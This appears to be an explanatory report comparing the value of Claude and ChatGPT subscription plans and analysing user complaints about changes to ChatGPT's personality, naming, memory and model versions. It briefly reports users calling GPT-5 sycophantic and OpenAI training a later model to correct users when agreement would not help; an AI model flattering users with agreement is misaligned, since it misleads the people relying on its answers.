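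Dividing a job's API price by the share of a plan's allowance it uses gives a dollar value for the plan. The result depends on the mix of token types, because a company may charge a lot for one type in its API but deduct very little for it from a subscription allowance. Megalaa and colleagues therefore say it makes no sense to give a plan a dollar value without naming the model and the kind of work.

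Their main result was that Claude's $20, $100 and $200 plans offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's when subscribers used each company's everyday agent model. Huxiu gives the amounts for the $20 plans. The figures for the strongest models come from Parekh (2026), a post in the newsletter *AI* about the tests. The table adds the June results and a later estimate by the researcher Adam Holter, which Huxiu also reports.

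| Estimate | Monthly price | Claude | ChatGPT | After OpenAI's increases of 29 October? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, June | $200 | About $8,000 | About $14,000 | No |
| SemiAnalysis, October, everyday models | $20 | $1,178 with Opus 5.5 | $211 with GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| SemiAnalysis, October, strongest models | $200 | $2,485 with Fable 5.1 | $2,897 with GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Holter, 23 November | $20 | About 4.3 times ChatGPT | – | Yes |
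| Holter, 23 November | $200 | About 2.2 times ChatGPT | – | Yes |

ChatGPT was slightly ahead with the strongest models. But Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their plan's allowance on Fable, leaving the other half for other models. Parekh adds that OpenAI's Pro plans have no five-hour limit, which makes it easier to use the full allowance.

The comparison of the $200 plans is out of date, because SemiAnalysis ran its tests before OpenAI reversed its cut. If the $2,897 figure is for the reduced allowance, the restored one would be worth about $5,800. The comparison of the $20 plans is more current, because OpenAI didn't change the Plus allowance.

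Holter's estimates came out during the week when OpenAI was undercharging for GPT-6.2. If he measured those models on a live meter, his results overstate the value ChatGPT offered after the correction. Huxiu also cites his estimate that Google's $200-level plan offered about 1.6 times the value of ChatGPT Pro. Some of Google's plans also include YouTube Premium and cloud storage.

The October figures are all based on agent work. ChatGPT subscribers also had a separate Chat allowance, while Claude's single allowance already had to cover chat. So $211 probably understates what Plus was worth to subscribers who used up their Codex allowance and then turned to Chat. These are the subscribers who are now complaining.

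### Reading the dollar figures

API-equivalent value is a poor guide to what a subscriber costs the company, since API prices include a margin. It can also fall when the subscriber has lost nothing. Parekh notes that the dollar value of OpenAI's plans fell when the company cut the API price of GPT-6.1 Sol, although the plans' token limits stayed the same.

Price differences also inflate the gap between the two companies' usage limits when it is measured in dollars. Popular AI's *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Sol. At those rates, a Claude plan would appear to be worth twice as much as a ChatGPT plan with the same token limits. Huxiu reports that on the $200 plans, Claude provided about 2.8 times as many tokens as ChatGPT with GPT-6.1 Sol. That lead is still large, but smaller than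 the fivefold gap in dollars.

Tokens don't measure finished work either. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the price per token indicates "almost nothing about what a task costs", because an agent works in a loop and sometimes fails. Suppose one model costs $2 an attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $3 and succeeds nine times in ten. Retrying until the job is done costs an average of $4 with the first model and $3.33 with the second. Popular AI found a similar trade-off in early coding tests in September. Opus 5.5 was ahead on quality and speed, but GPT-6 Sol cost much less per attempt.

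A Plus subscriber who wants the most agent work for $20 has a reason to try Claude, but Claude doesn't have a separate allowance for chat either. Subscribers who mainly want one could get it by paying each company $20, since a coding job on one account can't use up the other's allowance.

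## The complaints about ChatGPT's personality

Some users cared more about how ChatGPT talked to them than about how much they could use it. In late November, a headline in TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* linked one user's loss to a "major change" coming in December that others were "already dreading". But the user wrote that the personality had already gone, when almost nobody had the merged experience yet.

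### What the complainers were using

The Pro test began only on 24 November, and many people had objected on social media before that, as Punto Informatico noted.

The table compares the TechRadar quotation with four other complaints. Blake (2026) reported the complaint about GPT-6.2 in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, and Keverenge reported the one about names. The novelist is the Plus subscriber who posted on OpenAI's developer forum. The oldest complaint comes from another post on that forum, *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*.

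| Complaint | Date | What the writer was using | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality "completely gone" | Late November | Not stated in the headline | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 is worse than GPT-5.6 | By 24 November | ChatGPT as GPT-6.2 arrived | New model |
| ChatGPT no longer uses the writer's name | 26 November | Mode not stated | Instruction from OpenAI |
| Novelist rejects automatic routing | By 26 November | A Plus account, so not the merged experience | Fear of the coming change |
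| Tone is "corporate, repetitive, and robotic" | After 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Model update |

Only the first writer could plausibly have been describing the merged experience, and only if they were one of the Pro testers. The complaint could also have come from someone who had opened Work and missed their usual ChatGPT, or someone whose chats had changed with the new model.

### Where a chatbot's personality comes from

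ChatGPT's personality depends on its training, OpenAI's hidden instructions, the user's settings and its memory of the user. If any of these changes, users can lose the personality they are used to.

Training has the deepest effect on a model's personality. After the model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. This pushes it towards a particular tone, which users can adjust but can't remove.

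Chat and Work have used differently trained models for months. On 6 August, OpenAI gave Chat its own version of GPT-5.6 Sol, tuned for everyday conversation, and left the version in Work and Codex unchanged, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that the GPT-6.2 Sol in Chat is also a special version.

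OpenAI hasn't said in its guidance on the merger which version it will use once Chat and Work are combined. If it uses the chat version for questions and the agent version for tasks, the tone could change partway through a conversation. If it uses the agent version for everything, people who only chat will get a different personality whatever their settings. It could also train one new version for both.

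OpenAI also gives the model instructions before each conversation, which users normally don't see. They can cover anything from safety to how often the model uses someone's name. OpenAI can change them without retraining the model, and users may notice only because the replies are different. An agent needs instructions about tools and approvals that a chat model doesn't, so OpenAI has probably had to write new ones for the merged experience. It has not published them.

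Users can choose ChatGPT's base style. Besides the default, OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* lists Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. When a user asks whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient reply confirms this and names the tribe of ants, while the Cynical reply adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive. Users can also write custom instructions. TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* describes using "Be talkative and conversational" to make GPT-5 feel warmer.

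Changing the base style affects every chat, including existing ones, so the setting belongs to the account. That is a reason to expect it to survive the merger. But OpenAI's page predates Work and covers only chats, so it doesn't guarantee that the style or the custom instructions will carry over.

Even if they do, users may see less of the personality they chose if ChatGPT answers more often with finished documents. OpenAI says the base style doesn't apply to things like email drafts, résumés and code, where ChatGPT follows the request and its context. If the choir organiser has chosen Friendly, her slides for the committee can still be formal.

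OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, and some people had built a personality into theirs. Someone who used one as a companion or writing partner could therefore lose that personality without seeing the merged experience.

Memory works less visibly. At first ChatGPT saved only what users told it during a conversation, and in April 2025 it also began to draw on past chats, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026). Since June 2026 it has updated its memory in the background, including what it has inferred about the user. Users can check and correct this memory on a summary page.

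A saved memory can override the personality a user has selected. OpenAI gives the example of a remembered preference for serious, professional replies, which can weaken that personality's traits. After the merger, ChatGPT might infer such a preference from a user's requests for spreadsheets and reports, even if the same person wants jokes outside work.

In its October release notes, OpenAI did not announce a shared memory for Chat and Work like the one Anthropic had given Claude's two modes. Chat and Work may already have shared a memory, but users who rely on memory have reason to check the summary page after they get the merged version.

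### Whether GPT-6.2 was the cause

OpenAI changed the models shortly before it began testing the merger. It released GPT-6.2 in Work and Codex on 17 November and in Chat less than a week later, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026). Levytam reported the Chat release late on 23 November, US time, and the merger test began the next day.

The new model reached far more people than the test did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people get GPT-6.2 in Chat and one in 1,000 complains about its personality, while 10,000 people test the merged experience and one in 100 complains. The first group makes 1,000 complaints and the second makes 100. Although the testers are ten times as likely to complain, about 91% of the complaints come from people who have only the new model.

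Blake described users mourning GPT-5.6 and calling its replacement inferior. The headline quoted one of them as saying "this is painful". They were complaining about the models, so the merger isn't needed to explain their complaint.

Criticism of GPT-6.2 began before it reached Chat. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 18 November that early testers had complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing replies. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but admitted that it could still improve the user experience. These complaints were mostly about how well the models worked, so they are little evidence of the personality of the version in Chat, which came out days later.

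GPT-6.2 is therefore the more likely cause of most personality complaints in late November, though not necessarily of the one in TechRadar's headline. Until OpenAI retires GPT-5.6 on 23 December, anyone who can still select it can give both models the same request with the same settings. If the old personality returns with GPT-5.6, GPT-6.2 is probably responsible for the change. Otherwise, the cause may be the settings, memory or mode.

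### Why ChatGPT stopped using people's names

The clearest personality complaint is also the one OpenAI has explained. Keverenge links to the posts on X, where each post's ID number encodes the time it was made. Those numbers supply the last two dates here:

- **September:** Some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. OpenAI later told the model to use names less, though it has not said when.
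- **23 November:** GPT-6.2 arrived in Chat.
- **26 November:** A user wrote on X that ChatGPT had not used their name in six conversations, although it knew their name and preferences. Similar reports appeared on Reddit at about the same time.
- **7 December:** Justin Bleuel of OpenAI thanked that user and announced a fix, writing that the company had "admittedly, overcorrected".

ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid using their names unless asked. This was weak evidence, because a model can be wrong about its own instructions, but Bleuel later confirmed that OpenAI had asked "the previous model" to use names less often.

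His wording suggests that OpenAI may have written the instruction for a model that used names too much and then kept it for GPT-6.2, which may have followed it too strictly. Levytam lists better instruction following among the improvements in the Chat version. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, and Bleuel's "asked" could also refer to training.

ChatGPT called one user by generic pet names even though it remembered the nickname they preferred. The user had posted in a Reddit forum for people who have relationships with chatbots. Someone in that position could find every setting intact and still feel that the personality they had built was gone.

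One of the Reddit threads was about GPT-6.2 Instant and "other ChatGPT chat models", so the problem also occurred outside the merged experience. The user in TechRadar's headline could have been affected too. But a ban on names wouldn't by itself make ChatGPT's replies less funny or show less interest in a user's novel. If the fix restores the names and a user still finds ChatGPT cold, something else is making it seem cold.

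### The GPT-4o precedent

OpenAI had faced a much larger outcry in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and planned to shut down GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Users complained about errors and message limits, but *The Reason for the GPT-5 Backlash Is More Worrisome Than Its Bugginess* (Rowles, 2025) reports that the most emotional complaints were about the loss of GPT-4o's personality. One Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post got more than 10,000 upvotes.

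Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and kept the model for paying users. OpenAI retired it for good on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions.

OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. That estimate seems low for a service that had more than 900 million weekly users by the spring, so the number choosing GPT-4o was probably higher than 100,000. OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to subscribers, so the percentage also understates interest among the people who could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers.

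Users kept complaining after GPT-4o returned, and some of their complaints conflicted. They had at first called GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic (too eager to agree), according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026). Months later, Tom's Guide's *What happened to ChatGPT-5?* reported that users found GPT-5 less personal and harder to use creatively.

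OpenAI kept adjusting the tone. In March 2026 it reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's use of phrases that teased what the model could say next. In May it released GPT-5.5 Instant with more personalisation and fewer unnecessary emoji. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) pointed out that even subtle changes of tone can cause a backlash. The person who made the "robotic" complaint objected to a further update on 28 May. Four weeks later OpenAI made the same model more conversational, according to Mirchandani's *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (2026).

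In August, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol plainer and more direct in Chat, yet by November users were mourning GPT-5.6. So people get attached to a model because they are used to it, not only because it is warm. Those who have spent months adjusting their instructions to suit a model may also have to start again when OpenAI replaces it.

That is a real loss, and restoring the old model only postpones it. GPT-4o's return gave subscribers six more months with it. OpenAI could similarly keep a separate Chat tab for a while, but a user's ChatGPT could still change with the next model.

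### How much use is personal

About 70 percent of people used ChatGPT outside work, according to an OpenAI survey. TechRadar cited the survey while GPT-4o was still available to subscribers, so the figure predates Work. OpenAI's autumn user counts suggest that only about 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users used an agent, but they don't show how many of the others were chatting for personal reasons.

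Personal use is much broader than companionship. The couple planning a trip to Portugal are personal users, and they might be delighted if ChatGPT finished the itinerary for them. The 70 percent figure is why OpenAI can't design the merged experience only for office work, but it doesn't mean that 70 percent of users want a warmer chatbot.

Some users rely on ChatGPT's warmth. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. She also said some users who lost GPT-4o might grieve as they would for a friend.

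### The case for a plainer style

In August, OpenAI illustrated its preference for plainer replies with a question about cycling across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant gave a list of conditions, a caveat about mist and a warning about dangerous surf. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a dry ride with a headwind and suggested a light wind layer. When the user added a departure time, it updated the advice without repeating the forecast.

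OpenAI also wanted the model to correct users when agreeing wouldn't help. On the company's internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers with at least one factual error 68 percent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. The two models differed in much more than style, so this doesn't show that a plain style makes a model more accurate.

The argument for plain replies is stronger when an agent is about to act. If the choir organiser has to approve a hotel booking for thirty people, she needs to see the price and cancellation terms, which chatty paragraphs could hide.

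OpenAI also has safety reasons to limit some kinds of intimacy. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, to recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic roleplay with users the company believes are under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

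ChatGPT can still offer adults a choice of personalities. A friendly reply can disagree with the user, and OpenAI says choosing a personality doesn't change the model's abilities or safety rules. A plain default with warmer options would suit both groups, provided those options work in the merged ChatGPT.

OpenAI takes personality seriously. In March, Altman generally agreed with a user who called ChatGPT's "humanity" its most distinguishing characteristic, and the company fixed the name problem eleven days after the post on X. But its replies about the merger have mainly been about usage limits. People who have spent months shaping how ChatGPT talks to them also need to know whether their style, custom instructions and memory will carry over, and which version of the model will answer them.
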